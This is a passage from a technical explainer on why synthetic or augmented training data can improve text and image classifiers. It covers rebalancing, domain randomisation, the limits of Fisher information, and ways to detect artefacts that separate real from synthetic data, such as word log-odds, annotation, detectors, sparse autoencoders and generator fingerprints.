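Both corrections also made the models greatly overestimate the probability of the rare class. Repeating the hateful posts multiplies the predicted odds of "hateful" for every post, as in the example of the 125 copies. If 10% of real posts are hateful and the developer repeats them until they make up half of the training set, the odds are multiplied by 9. Posts that score 0.9 are then hateful only half the time, which would mislead a moderator who treated the score as a probability. Dividing the odds by 9 fixes the scores. With SMOTE or LLM-written examples, this fix is only approximate because the synthetic examples change the features of the class as well as its size.

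To check for this mechanism, a developer can lower the old classifier's threshold until it flags as many real posts as the new one does. If the two then perform about equally well, changing the threshold alone gives about the same improvement as adding the synthetic examples.

### Broken shortcuts

Unrealistic data can also stop a shortcut from predicting the label. In domain randomisation, a developer uses a simulator to render training images with random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on such images, with textures that were not meant to look realistic, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, quotes their reasoning that, with enough variety in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation".

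In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs of sheep and goats, the background (meadow for sheep, rock for goats) identifies the animal correctly in 90% of them. The animal's shape is harder to read and identifies it correctly in 85%. A classifier that could use only one of these cues would use the background. Adding 3,000 rendered images with equally reliable shapes but random backgrounds reduces the background's accuracy to (900 + 1,500)/4,000, or 60%, across the combined images, so the classifier would use shape instead. Its accuracy would fall from 90% to 85% on photographs from the original source, but rise from 50% to 85% on photographs in which background and animal are unrelated. Real classifiers combine cues, so the change would be less abrupt.

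A higher score on a shifted test with a flat or lower score on a same-distribution test therefore suggests that augmentation broke a shortcut. This is not proof, since the hate speech paraphrases produced the same pattern and wrong labels may have contributed. A more direct check is to change the suspected shortcut in real test examples, such as by pasting the goats onto meadows, and compare how many predictions change for classifiers trained with and without augmentation.

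Randomisation helps only if the developer knows which features are irrelevant. Random colours are harmless when the task is to find a box on a table, but they would destroy a core feature in a classifier for skin disease, where colour matters.

Offenhuber argues more broadly that the quality of synthetic data depends on how well they serve a particular purpose and no longer on what they represent. For example, if a vision model fails to recognise people in hats, developers can paint hats onto the training images without asking how many people wear hats. Microsoft's Face Synthetics dataset contains rendered faces with random features, chosen for variety more than for demographic accuracy.

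That is a reasonable account of utility, but it makes the test data more important. Offenhuber acknowledges that the trained model, rather than the data, must then correspond to reality, and that its behaviour in unusual cases is difficult to test. He also notes that models now often produce the labels that researchers call "ground truth". If the test labels come from a model too, a high score may show only that two models agree.

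### Labels that carry a stronger model's knowledge

A developer with a few hundred examples can generate more with an LLM, which has learned from far more text. The classifier may learn from the LLM's outputs which features go with which label, even if the outputs don't look like the real inputs.

Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, model this transfer for the training that LLMs receive after their initial training. Real examples shape the prompt given to a generating model, which adds information that those examples did not contain. They illustrate this with a simulation in which the target task consists of K + J clusters of points, but the real sample comes from only K of them. The generating model contains all K + J clusters, along with L others that may be irrelevant, so its samples spread beyond the real sample into some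 regions that the task requires and some that it does not. If the generated samples were compared only with the real sample, those in both kinds of region would count as unfaithful.

They also derive an upper limit on the gap between the trained model's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic training data. Leaving out constants, the limit is the sum of

- the distance between the real task's distribution and the generating model's
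- the distance between the generating model's distribution and that of the final synthetic data
- the gap that would remain even if the real data followed the synthetic distribution.

The limit rises with both distances. A model trained on distant data may do much better than the limit, but the theory does not predict that it will.

Kulynych and colleagues describe a practical case in which less typical data were more useful. Web images usually come with short, noisy captions that leave out much of what the picture shows. Betker and colleagues (2023) trained a captioning model on detailed descriptions and used it to write new captions for the training images of an image generator. The new captions were unlike typical web captions. Generators trained on them produced images that matched users' prompts more closely, mainly because of what the captioning model had learned about visual detail.

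The classifier learns the stronger model's errors along with its knowledge, as Lu and Smith found with LLM-written labels. If this mechanism explains the gain, the gain should rise and fall with the stronger model's accuracy on the task, and the classifier should start to make the same mistakes. Having the stronger model label real, unlabeled texts should also give much of the gain without any synthetic text.

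### Sheer volume

A larger training set usually means more training, because developers often train for a fixed number of passes through the data. A classifier with 100 times as many examples then also gets 100 times as many parameter updates. The patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney shows how easily the effect of this extra training can be mistaken for a benefit of synthetic text.

The experiments used four amounts of real data and six open LLMs of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. For the smallest set, of 165 patents, each LLM wrote about 22,000 to 28,000 new texts. Paraphrasing yielded only about 400 usable texts per LLM, since each patent had at most three paraphrases. Only one of the four prompts for new texts was for a patent. The others were for questions and answers, a structured summary or a comparison with existing technology. The new texts were about 2.5 times as far from the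 real patents as the paraphrases were, as measured by maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of texts.

The table gives micro-F1 for BERT-for-Patents, a language model trained on patents. It also gives the correlation between how far the synthetic texts are from the real ones and the gain from adding them.

| Real patents | Real only | Best augmented set | Correlation of distance with gain |
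|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 0.120 | 0.702 (new texts) | +0.95 |
| 781 | 0.239 | 0.763 (paraphrases) | −0.50 |
| 1,409 | 0.637 | 0.793 (paraphrases) | −0.73 |
| 9,566 | 0.876 | 0.883 (paraphrases) | −0.05 |

The 0.239 is unreliable, because five training runs gave scores from 0.000 to 0.532.

Each correlation uses 14 points, from seven generator setups and two methods. With 165 patents, the points fall into two groups. The paraphrases were close to the real patents and scored zero with all six LLMs, while the new texts were further away and scored 0.63 to 0.70. The correlation of +0.95 is therefore mainly a comparison between two methods, one of which supplied more than 50 times as many texts, and is not evidence that greater distance makes a text more useful. Once there was enough real data to train a working classifier, texts closer to the real patents did better.

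Two of Yousefiramandi and Cooney's other results cast doubt on their explanation that the paraphrases failed partly because the 165 source patents lacked diversity. Exact copies of the patents are less diverse than paraphrases, but a classifier trained only on copies scored 0.678. With 100 paraphrases per patent, about 16,500 in all, the score was 0.673.

The amount of training is a more likely explanation. The classifier trained on 16 texts per update for at most ten passes through the data, which allows about 110 updates with 165 patents and more than 15,000 with 25,000 texts. Each patent has only a few of the 64 possible labels, so a classifier early in training can quickly reduce its errors by predicting no labels. The paraphrases may have provided just enough training to reach that stage. Training longer on the original patents, which is nearly the same as adding copies of them, would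 probably have produced most of the reported gain.

Some of the gain depended on new text. Macro-F1 was 0.475 with the best synthetic set and 0.423 with copies. ModernBERT, a more general classifier, had a micro-F1 of 0.622 with synthetic texts and 0.354 with copies. Its results are less certain because some changed substantially when the researchers reran them with different software and numerical precision. The change in class balance cannot explain the whole gain either. Giving rare labels more influence during training raised the score of BERT-for-Patents from 0.120 to 0.483 but lowered ModernBERT's.

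The researchers also tested whether the classifier was using label names in the texts as a shortcut. At least one label name appeared in 79 to 91% of the synthetic texts, depending on the LLM, and in 50% of the real patents. Hiding those names in both training and test texts lowered the best score from 0.702 to 0.654, so the names account for only a small part of the gain.

Another experiment held the total number of training texts fixed and varied the share of real ones, repeating the 165 patents as needed. BERT-for-Patents scored highest, at 0.704, when 20 to 30% of the texts were real, compared with 0.678 for real text alone and 0.290 for synthetic text alone. These figures show that the repeated real texts did better than purely synthetic text, although the paper's discussion states the opposite. In a training set of 25,000 texts, the best mixture would contain each real patent 30 to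 45 times. This repetition gives the real data extra weight, as in the example of the two averages.

Synthetic data also helped less outside patents when there was more real data. On scientific abstracts with 336 possible labels, adding new synthetic texts raised ModernBERT's micro-F1 by 0.187 when there were 652 real abstracts and by 0.041 when there were 1,630.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also examined why the same texts made search worse. They counted two patents as relevant to each other if they shared enough labels, a rough substitute for patent examiners' judgments, and scored how well a search placed relevant documents in its first ten results. Part of the 25 to 37% drop occurred because the synthetic texts enlarged the collection, leaving more documents that could fill those ten places. But the score still fell by 3 to 10% when they used synthetic texts only to train the search model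 and then searched real patents. Keeping only the texts written as patents did not help much either, and the score for the enlarged collection was still about 30% lower. A classifier can succeed with any features that predict the labels, but a search system also depends on how similar individual documents are to one another.

### How accuracy can rise without new information

In *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove a result that seems to rule out many of these gains. They use Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on an unknown quantity θ. The more Fisher information a sample contains, the more precise an unbiased estimate of θ can be.

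Let X be a real sample and S a synthetic one from a generator whose settings depend only on X. The probability of obtaining both is

p(X, S | θ) = p(X | θ) · p(S | X).

The second factor does not contain θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ removes the second term. The Fisher information in both samples together is therefore the same as in the real one alone:

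I(X, S) = I(X).

Someone who receives only the synthetic sample has at most I(X), and possibly much less. For example, the bootstrap is a standard statistical method that draws new samples from an existing one, but a million draws from a survey of 100 people contain no more information about the population than the original survey.

The theorem is compatible with the gain from lower variance, because a biased estimate can be more accurate than the best unbiased one. In the example with v = 1 and b = 2, the synthetic average is a fixed number that contains no Fisher information about θ. For normally distributed data, no unbiased estimate could have an error below 1, but the weighted average had an error of 0.8 because the synthetic average was close enough to θ and had a suitable weight.

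Dale and colleagues call the basis for such a guess prior knowledge, and they see augmentation as a way to put it into a model. In one of their examples, a fault deletes every second head from a series of coin flips. If 200 flips of a fair coin produce 100 heads and 100 tails, the record shows 50 heads and 100 tails. An analyst who knows about the fault can add 50 synthetic heads to get the correct share. The added heads contain no new observations, only the analyst's knowledge of the fault. Similarly, a developer who breaks a shortcut by rotating images or randomising their backgrounds is adding the knowledge that orientation or background doesn't matter to the classification.

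The theorem also assumes that the generator depends only on the developer's own sample. An LLM has learned from other text, and if that text reflects the real distribution, the LLM's outputs can contain information that X lacks. Kulynych and colleagues cite medical imaging work by Ktena and colleagues, whose generator had also learned from unlabeled images from the places where the classifier would be used. Adding the generator's images made the classifier perform more consistently across demographic groups and better at new clinical sites.

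The theorem limits what a classifier can learn from the data, but a classifier may learn far less than that limit allows. Copies of 165 patents contain no more information than the originals, but they gave the classifier enough training to use that information. Moving a threshold adds no information either. The GAN argument is consistent with the theorem, since a perfect generator does not improve the classifier. A "bad" generator helps the classifier make better use of the unlabeled real examples.

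Dale and colleagues warn mainly about statistical inference, where the harm is clearest. An analyst who adds 900 synthetic records to 100 real ones and treats them all as real will report a confidence interval about a third of its proper width (the square root of 10 is 3.2). A classifier's training records do not need to be real, because its developer can measure its errors on real examples. Kulynych and colleagues note that a few hundred examples from the setting where the classifier will operate may be enough for this test, even when training would take thousands. Without those examples, a developer cannot reliably tell whether the prior knowledge built into the generator was right.

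## Finding the features that differ between real and synthetic data

To judge whether a gain comes from core features or artefacts, a developer needs to know which features differ between the real and synthetic data. Word counts, human annotators, a trained detector and the internal features of a language model can each help identify some of these differences. All four methods need a sample of real examples. They work best when applied to one class at a time, because otherwise a difference in class balance can look like a difference in features.

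### Word association by class

The simplest method starts from labeled real and synthetic texts and counts how many texts in each class contain a given word. If the word occurs in a of n₁ hateful posts and b of n₀ harmless ones, its log-odds ratio is

ℓ = ln[a/(n₁ − a)] − ln[b/(n₀ − b)].

A positive value means that the word is more common in hateful posts, and zero means that it has no association with the label. The developer calculates ℓ separately for the real and the synthetic data and ranks the words by the difference. In this invented example, each class has 1,000 posts:

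| Word | Real: hateful / harmless | ℓ (real) | Synthetic: hateful / harmless | ℓ (synthetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a slur | 300 / 20 | 3.04 | 10 / 8 | 0.23 |
| "woman" | 100 / 90 | 0.12 | 250 / 90 | 1.22 |

In the real posts, the slur is a strong sign of hate and "woman" is a very weak one. In the synthetic posts, the slur loses nearly all its association with the label, as it did in the paraphrased hate speech, and "woman" gains one. A classifier trained on the synthetic posts could therefore learn to flag posts for mentioning women.

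Rare words need smoothing. A word that occurs in three hateful posts and no harmless ones has an infinite log-odds ratio, which would put it at the top of the list. This is usually fixed by adding a small number, such as 0.5, to each of the four counts. The rare word's log-odds ratio is then 1.95, while the slur's ratio in the real data changes only slightly, from 3.04 to 3.02.

Even 1.95 is more than "woman" gets in the synthetic data, although it rests on three posts. The developer should therefore also calculate the standard error, which is approximately

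√[1/a + 1/(n₁ − a) + 1/b + 1/(n₀ − b)].

With the smoothed counts, the standard error for the rare word is 1.5, so its change of 1.95 could easily be chance. The slur and "woman" both change by more than five standard errors between the real and synthetic data.

A word list can point to a real difference and still mislead about its effect. *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Bonatti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 1,000 yes-or-no questions about short passages, in the style of the BoolQ dataset. Many contained words such as "only", "not" or "significant", which often gave away that the answer was no. There were 31 such questions in the real data and 230 in the set generated by prompting the LLM with a list of topics. A classifier trained on that set had a macro-F1 of 0.19 on real questions, while always giving the more common answer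 would have scored at least 0.33.

Li and colleagues suspected that the classifier was relying on these six words instead of the passage, so they had the LLM rephrase the questions as web searches. Macro-F1 rose to 0.77, about the same as with 1,000 real questions. But 208 of the rephrased questions still contained the words, so removing them can't explain most of the improvement. For questions written from three examples, rephrasing cut the count from 90 to 30, yet macro-F1 fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.51. Something else about the questions, which counting these words could not identify, must have mattered too.

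### Blind annotation

Human readers can judge things that word counts miss, such as whether a post is hostile or sarcastic. The developer draws equal numbers of real and synthetic texts at random from each class, shuffles them and removes anything that identifies their source or intended label. At least two annotators then work through every text independently:

1. They assign a label under the guidelines used for the real dataset.
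2. They record which groups the text mentions or attacks.
3. They guess whether a person or an LLM wrote it. This question comes last because a suspicion about the source might influence the label.

The results are a rate of wrong labels, a breakdown by subgroup and the shares of real and synthetic texts that the annotators recognised.

The real texts serve as a control. Suppose annotators reject the label "hateful" for 45% of the synthetic hateful posts and 15% of the real ones. Some of the 45% reflects ordinary disagreement about what counts as hateful, so the 30-point difference is a better estimate of the error the generator introduced. With 200 posts in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 or 9 points. Small subgroups need extra sampling because a random sample might include only a few posts about disabled people, for example.

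Agreement between annotators limits how far anyone can trust these rates. Cohen's kappa corrects the observed agreement, p_o, for the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

If two annotators agree on 90% of texts and each calls half of them hateful, p_e is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If they agree on 90% but each calls only 5% hateful, p_e is 0.905 and kappa is −0.05. In the second case they never both call the same text hateful, so all their agreement is on texts that neither calls hateful. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar statistic that also handles more than two annotators and missing judgments.

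Annotators see one text at a time, so they can easily miss a fault of the whole set, such as too many sarcastic sentences that begin with "Oh".

LLMs can check labels more cheaply, but their errors are hard to separate from the dataset's. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked three LLMs whether 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English, were acceptable. The majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. In a similar check by CoLA's creators, native speakers disagreed with 13%. Kantamneni and colleagues treat the LLMs' vote as correct, and many of the disputed sentences do look ungrammatical. But some of the gap between the two rates may come from mistakes by the LLMs.

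### Real-versus-synthetic detectors

A developer can answer the annotators' third question automatically by training a detector to tell real texts from synthetic ones. The developer labels equal numbers of real and synthetic texts, trains the detector on some of them and tests it on the rest. A paraphrase and its original should both go in the training set or both in the test set, or the detector may recognise the content of a test text from training. The result is a balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real texts and the share of synthetic texts that the detector classifies correctly.

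Balanced accuracy has an exact link to the distance between the distributions. Let A be the set of texts that the detector classifies as real. It recognises a share P(A) of the real texts and 1 − Q(A) of the synthetic ones, so

balanced accuracy = ½[1 + P(A) − Q(A)].

The best possible detector classifies a text as real whenever P(x) is greater than Q(x), because this makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as it can be. That maximum is the total variation distance, TV, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Hence

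best possible balanced accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

If a detector tells real from synthetic data with 96% balanced accuracy, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.92, apart from sampling error. A low score is harder to interpret, because the synthetic data may be close to the real data or the detector may be weak.

Total variation distance does not depend on whether a difference matters. Suppose 96% of synthetic posts and 4% of real posts end in a full stop, and the two sets are otherwise identical. A detector that uses only the last character is right 96% of the time. If the developer deletes the final full stops from both sets, the distance falls from 0.92 to zero.

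Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single internal feature of a language model could separate human from ChatGPT-3.5 texts in one collection with an AUROC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The generated texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers' classifiers used the model's activations only at the last token (a word or piece of a word), which made them especially sensitive to how a text ended. Logistic regression on the same activations also responded most strongly to punctuation.

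### Explaining what a detector relies on

A detector may rely on something trivial, so the developer needs to know which features it uses. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) tested several ways of finding out on tables, where each feature is a named column. Its main example was Adult, a dataset of 47,876 census records with 14 columns. The researchers used a generator called TabSyn to produce ten synthetic versions of Adult and trained a detector made of decision trees on each. They did the same for Nursery, a smaller table with nine columns, using a generator called CTGAN. The Nursery detectors were right about 70% of the time, which implies a distance of at least about 0.4.

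Permutation importance shuffles one column across the test records and measures how much the detector's error grows. On Adult, the most important columns were age, weekly working hours, years of education (as a numerical code) and a census weight, the number of people each record represents. The ranking was mostly stable across the ten synthetic versions. It identifies the columns the detector relies on, but not how their synthetic values differ from the real ones.

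To see how a column's values affected the detector's output, Kapar and colleagues set the column to each possible value in turn and averaged the output over all records. The education codes in the real data are whole numbers, but TabSyn also produced values in between, which the detector used to recognise synthetic records. Rounding would remove that difference. The problem with occupation was less obvious, because records with an unknown occupation were about as common in the synthetic data as in the real data. The detector still recognised the synthetic ones easily, probably because the unknown occupation came with unrealistic values in other columns.

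Shapley values, which come from game theory, explain a single record's score by dividing the difference between that score and a baseline among the features. A feature's share is the average change in the score when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features. In an invented example with two features, the detector's probability that a record is real starts at 0.50. It falls to 0.30 if only age is known, to 0.40 if only education is known and to 0.04 if both are. Age lowers the score by 0.20 when it is added first and by 0.36 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.28. Education's is −0.18, and the two values add up to the full change of −0.46.

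One synthetic record in the Adult study described a 17-year-old woman who had left school after seventh or eighth grade. The detector gave it a 0.036 probability of being real. Shapley values that treated the columns as independent attributed most of the low probability to her age. A version that accounted for the links between columns divided it almost evenly between age and education. This fits the data better, because both values occur in real records but are rarely found together. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds had so little schooling, and the average age of people with that level was 49.

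A counterfactual explanation identifies small changes that would make the detector classify the record as real. One solution raised the education code from 4 to 8, and another changed her age to 22 and raised her weekly hours from 10 to 25. Both also changed the census weight, as did the other two solutions the researchers list. They explain that the weight has to fit the other columns. But the original weight was 261,872.28 and all four replacements were whole numbers, so the number's format may also have affected the classification.

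These explanations describe one detector and can miss differences that it did not use. If synthetic posts have both unusual punctuation and unusual politeness, a detector may use only the punctuation. For text, a practical approach is to remove the first difference from both datasets, train a new detector and repeat. If balanced accuracy falls from 96% to 60% after the developer standardises punctuation, most of the original score came from punctuation, but a distance of at least 0.2 remains to be explained. Developers also use detectors to filter out the most recognisable synthetic examples, which is risky because the detector can miss other differences in the examples that remain.

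### Comparing datasets by concept

A text has no columns such as age or education, but a sparse autoencoder can provide something similar. When an LLM reads a token, it produces a vector of activations, x. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer vector z in which nearly every entry is zero, then reconstructs x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Here the matrices W and vectors b are learned, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. In a common version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the second term penalises non-zero entries. Each entry of z is called a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a mention of dogs.

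In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues use these features to compare datasets. They run every text, regardless of its source, through the same "reader" LLM (Llama 3.3 70B) and record which of 65,536 features are active in it. They then subtract each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other and read the descriptions of the features with the largest differences. Another LLM writes each description after seeing ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not.

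They tested the method on known differences, comparing film descriptions from different genres and answers that a model had written in different tones. GPT-5 compared the top five features with the known difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related concept and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. Some matches were indirect. For an "organised" tone, one of the top features was about transitions between questions and answers in educational texts.

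Jiang and colleagues used the same features to find an artefact in the training data of Tulu 3, an open LLM. In a sample of 10,000 examples, they looked for pairs of features that occurred together unusually often although their descriptions had little in common. They found that mathematics and lists in the prompts occurred with "hope" in the answers, because the LLM that generated the answers had been instructed to include the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to write this sentence and also included it in answers to some programming questions, especially those with several parts and a named character. When the researchers gave the data to an LLM and asked for unexpected correlations, it missed this one.

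Only 61,521 of this autoencoder's features have descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that Goodfire, the company that released it, had removed many harmful features. A developer who used it to check whether synthetic hate speech lacked slurs might therefore find no difference, even if the slurs were missing.

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the comparison into a score for synthetic data. An LLM selects the features relevant to the task, and the score is the number of those features that occur in the synthetic data divided by the number that occur in a large set of real data. The score correlated at 0.95 with the performance of models trained on the synthetic data. But a feature counts as present if it is active in even one text. In the invented example above, a feature for the slur would count as present even though the slur's frequency in hateful posts had fallen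 from 30% to 1%.

An LLM can also describe the differences directly. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), GPT-3 generates hypotheses from a small sample of each dataset, and a second model checks them on a larger sample. The later *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) removes comparative words from the hypotheses, changing "contains more slang" to "contains slang", so that each is true or false of a single text.

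*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared the two approaches on answers from pairs of LLMs. Each method generated hypotheses from 1,000 prompts, and an LLM judge tested them on 500 others. The hypotheses were about equally accurate overall but differed in how abstract they were. For example, the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The LLM-based method described this as the use of tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method described the vertical bars and hyphens that draw them. Only the LLM-based method detected that a model trained on bad financial advice gave shorter answers than the original, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

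Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers to these prompts. A similar problem can arise with synthetic data if a flaw affects only a subgroup that has few examples in the sample.

Feature descriptions need checking against the texts that activate them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.99 but was automatically described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but not at all in French. A difference in how often such a feature activates could therefore reflect a change of language or dialect rather than of concept.

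The features are also somewhat arbitrary. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that one concept may be split across several features, that one feature may absorb another, and that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different sets of features. It also shows mathematically that two versions of a simplified linear autoencoder can reconstruct the activations equally well while distributing the same information differently among their features. A concept spread thinly over 20 features may therefore not appear near the top of the list.

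Across 113 classification tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent advantage for classifiers built on autoencoder features over simpler methods. They could also use logistic regression to find the faults in the CoLA labels and the punctuation artefact. Word counts and a simple detector are worth trying first, followed by an autoencoder or LLM for differences that those methods do not explain. *LatentDiff* (2026) applies a similar approach to images, where word counts are not available.

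### How easily a classifier learns each example

Synthetic data can also differ in how clearly each example shows its label. Lago and colleagues measured this by following a classifier through training. If p_t(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's own label at step t, then over T steps

confidence = (1/T) Σ p_t(y | x).

Variability is the standard deviation of those probabilities, and correctness is the share of steps at which the classifier predicts the example's label. An example with low variability is easy to learn if its confidence is high, but if its confidence is low, it is hard to learn and may be mislabeled.

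The researchers generated data with several open LLMs for four language tasks and compared these measures between the synthetic and human data. In two of the tasks, classifying film reviews by sentiment and tweets by emotion, most synthetic sets were easier than the human ones. For the tweets, even the largest generator, Gemma 3 27B, produced no examples in the hard region. The researchers tried four prompts, ranging from a basic task description to an explicit request for ambiguous examples, but the choice of prompt made no consistent difference.

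Easy examples were much less useful when they were synthetic. Lago and colleagues trained classifiers on the easiest third of each dataset (the examples with the highest confidence) and tested them on real film-review sentences with five sentiment labels. Training on human sentences gave an accuracy of 56.5%, while training on sentences by Gemma 3 12B gave 19.9%, about the same as random guessing. One possible reason is that the easiest synthetic sentences came mostly from one or two classes. The developer could check this by counting their labels.

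Matching the human pattern did not guarantee useful data either. Llama 3.1 8B produced sentiment examples with nearly the same learnability as the human ones, but a classifier trained on the full synthetic set reached 40.7% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for the full human set. Two datasets can be equally easy to learn for different reasons. The measures are most useful for choosing which texts to read. The easiest synthetic examples are a good place to look for stock phrases, and the hardest are a good place to look for wrong labels.

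Difficulty also depends on the classifier. Replacing RoBERTa with other models shifted the difficulty of the synthetic examples more systematically than that of the human ones, which suggests that some synthetic examples were easy only for particular models.

### Deciding which differences matter

After these checks, the developer may have a long list of differences, many of them harmless. To help sort them, the developer can test whether changing a feature in a real post would change the post's correct label, by having annotators label original and edited versions without knowing which are which. The developer can also check whether the feature predicts the label in the complete training set, including the real examples.

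| Difference in the synthetic posts | Would editing it change the correct label? | Does it predict the label in training? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all end in a full stop | No | Only if one class has more synthetic posts | Harmless if both classes are equally synthetic |
| Hateful posts mention women more often | No | Yes | Possible shortcut |
| Hateful posts contain fewer slurs | Sometimes | Less than in real posts | Depends on whether they are still hateful |
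| Posts labeled hateful contain no hostility | Yes | No | Loss of a core feature |

Whether a difference matters depends on how the developer uses the data. For example, if full stops are more common in synthetic posts and only the hateful class contains synthetic posts, the classifier can learn to treat a full stop as a sign of hate. This is source-label confounding, and it can make even a trivial artefact affect the classifier. A lack of slurs in the synthetic posts is harder to interpret, because a post can be hateful without one and people sometimes quote or reclaim them. The developer has to relabel a sample to find out whether the hostility disappeared along with the slurs.

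Long lists also contain differences due to chance. If a developer tests 65,536 features at the usual 5% significance level, about 3,300 would appear to differ even if both samples came from the same source. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature here must differ by about five standard errors to count as significant. The changes in the slur and in "woman" would narrowly meet that threshold.

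The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The developer accepts the first k features. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted differences are false if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

A simpler option is to search one half of the data for features that differ, then test only the top 20 in the other half, so the correction has to cover only 20 tests. Kempf and colleagues used held-out prompts in a similar way, but without a formal correction. Paraphrases of the same post are not independent, so they should all stay in the same half, and the standard errors should be clustered by post.

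Statistical significance is a poor guide to importance in large datasets. With 100,000 texts on each side, a feature that occurs in 50% of one set and 51% of the other differs by about 4.5 standard errors. It is more useful to compare the difference with the one between two real sources, such as posts from two platforms. If a feature's frequency varies by 10 points between platforms, a difference of one point in the synthetic data is unlikely to matter much. A slur that falls from 30% to 1% of hateful posts has changed by far more than that variation.

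## Checking which features the trained classifier uses

A difference between real and synthetic data affects a classifier only if the classifier relies on the property that differs. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Task-Oriented Generative Model Selections on Synthetic Data Training*, replaced real credit card records with synthetic ones and trained nine kinds of fraud classifier. One generator preserved the correlations between pairs of features, yet AUROC was lower than with real data for all nine classifiers. Another generator, CTGAN, lost the correlations but raised AUROC for six of the nine, although its data gave the lowest accuracy for all nine. CTGAN's records also contained far more fraud (59% compared with 0.17%), which may explain the gain in AUROC. All the scores may be too high, because the researchers fitted the generators before setting aside the test records.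 Still, a developer who wanted a high AUROC and compared only the correlations would have chosen the worse dataset for most of the classifiers.

To test directly which features the classifier relies on, the developer trains it separately on the real data and on the augmented data, with identical settings. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds, because classifiers trained on the same data can use different features. A third version, trained on the real data plus enough copies of it to match the augmented set in size, separates the effect of the new texts from the effect of longer training.

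### When the source of an example predicts its label

An artefact that looks unimportant most easily becomes a shortcut when the source of the posts is confounded with their label. A developer who is short of harmful posts may have an LLM write them and collect the harmless ones from a real platform. Suppose a stock phrase appears in 90% of the synthetic harmful posts and 2% of the real harmless ones. With 1,000 posts in each class, a rule that flags every post containing the phrase correctly classifies 900 harmful posts and 980 harmless ones, for a training accuracy of 94%. The rule would be about as accurate on a test set drawn at random from the same collection.

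If the phrase appears in 2% of real harmful posts, as it does in harmless posts, the rule's recall on real posts is 2%. It correctly classifies 98% of harmless posts, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing.

The rule's training accuracy depends on how the developer mixes the sources. The values in the table hold if the classes are the same size and the LLM uses the phrase equally often in both.

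| Harmful posts | Harmless posts | Phrase in harmful / harmless | Accuracy of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic | All real | 90% / 2% | 94% |
| 90% synthetic | All real | 81% / 2% | 90% |
| Half synthetic | All real | 46% / 2% | 72% |
| Half synthetic | Half synthetic | 46% / 46% | 50% |

Adding real harmful posts weakens the rule only gradually. Making both classes half synthetic completely removes the phrase's link to the label, even though the phrase becomes more common in the training set overall.

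This fix fails if the two classes contain different artefacts, for instance because a different LLM generated each. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the traits that distinguish one LLM's texts from another's. Such traces can also be independent of subject. In experiments for *Premonition* (2024), detectors trained on pictures of subjects such as birds and plants could easily tell real from synthetic pictures of food.

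*From Fake to Real* (2023) warns that adding synthetic images to real ones can bias a classifier towards using the differences between them, even when the developer added the synthetic images to remove another bias, such as a link between gender and smiling. It proposes training first on balanced synthetic images and then on real ones.

### A classifier that learned generator fingerprints

Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024), in *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, found an extreme case of source-label confounding in an industrial task. A company sells holographic security labels that customers scan with a phone to check that a product is genuine. Peeling off a label exposes a grid-like pattern, and a classifier has to mark each scan "void" if the pattern is visible and "authentic" if it isn't.

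The researchers had about 240,000 authentic and 20,000 void real scans for training. They used two image generators, BicycleGAN and a diffusion model called Palette, and trained a separate copy of both for each class. Each copy turned factory pictures of labels into 50,000 synthetic scans. They then trained the classifier on different combinations of these scans and tested it on about 29,000 real scans. The table gives averages over five runs on cropped images.

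| Authentic scans in training | Void scans in training | Authentic scans recognised | Void scans recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | 99% | 84% | 91% |
| BicycleGAN | Real | 12% | 98% | 56% |
| Palette | Real | 42% | 96% | 76% |
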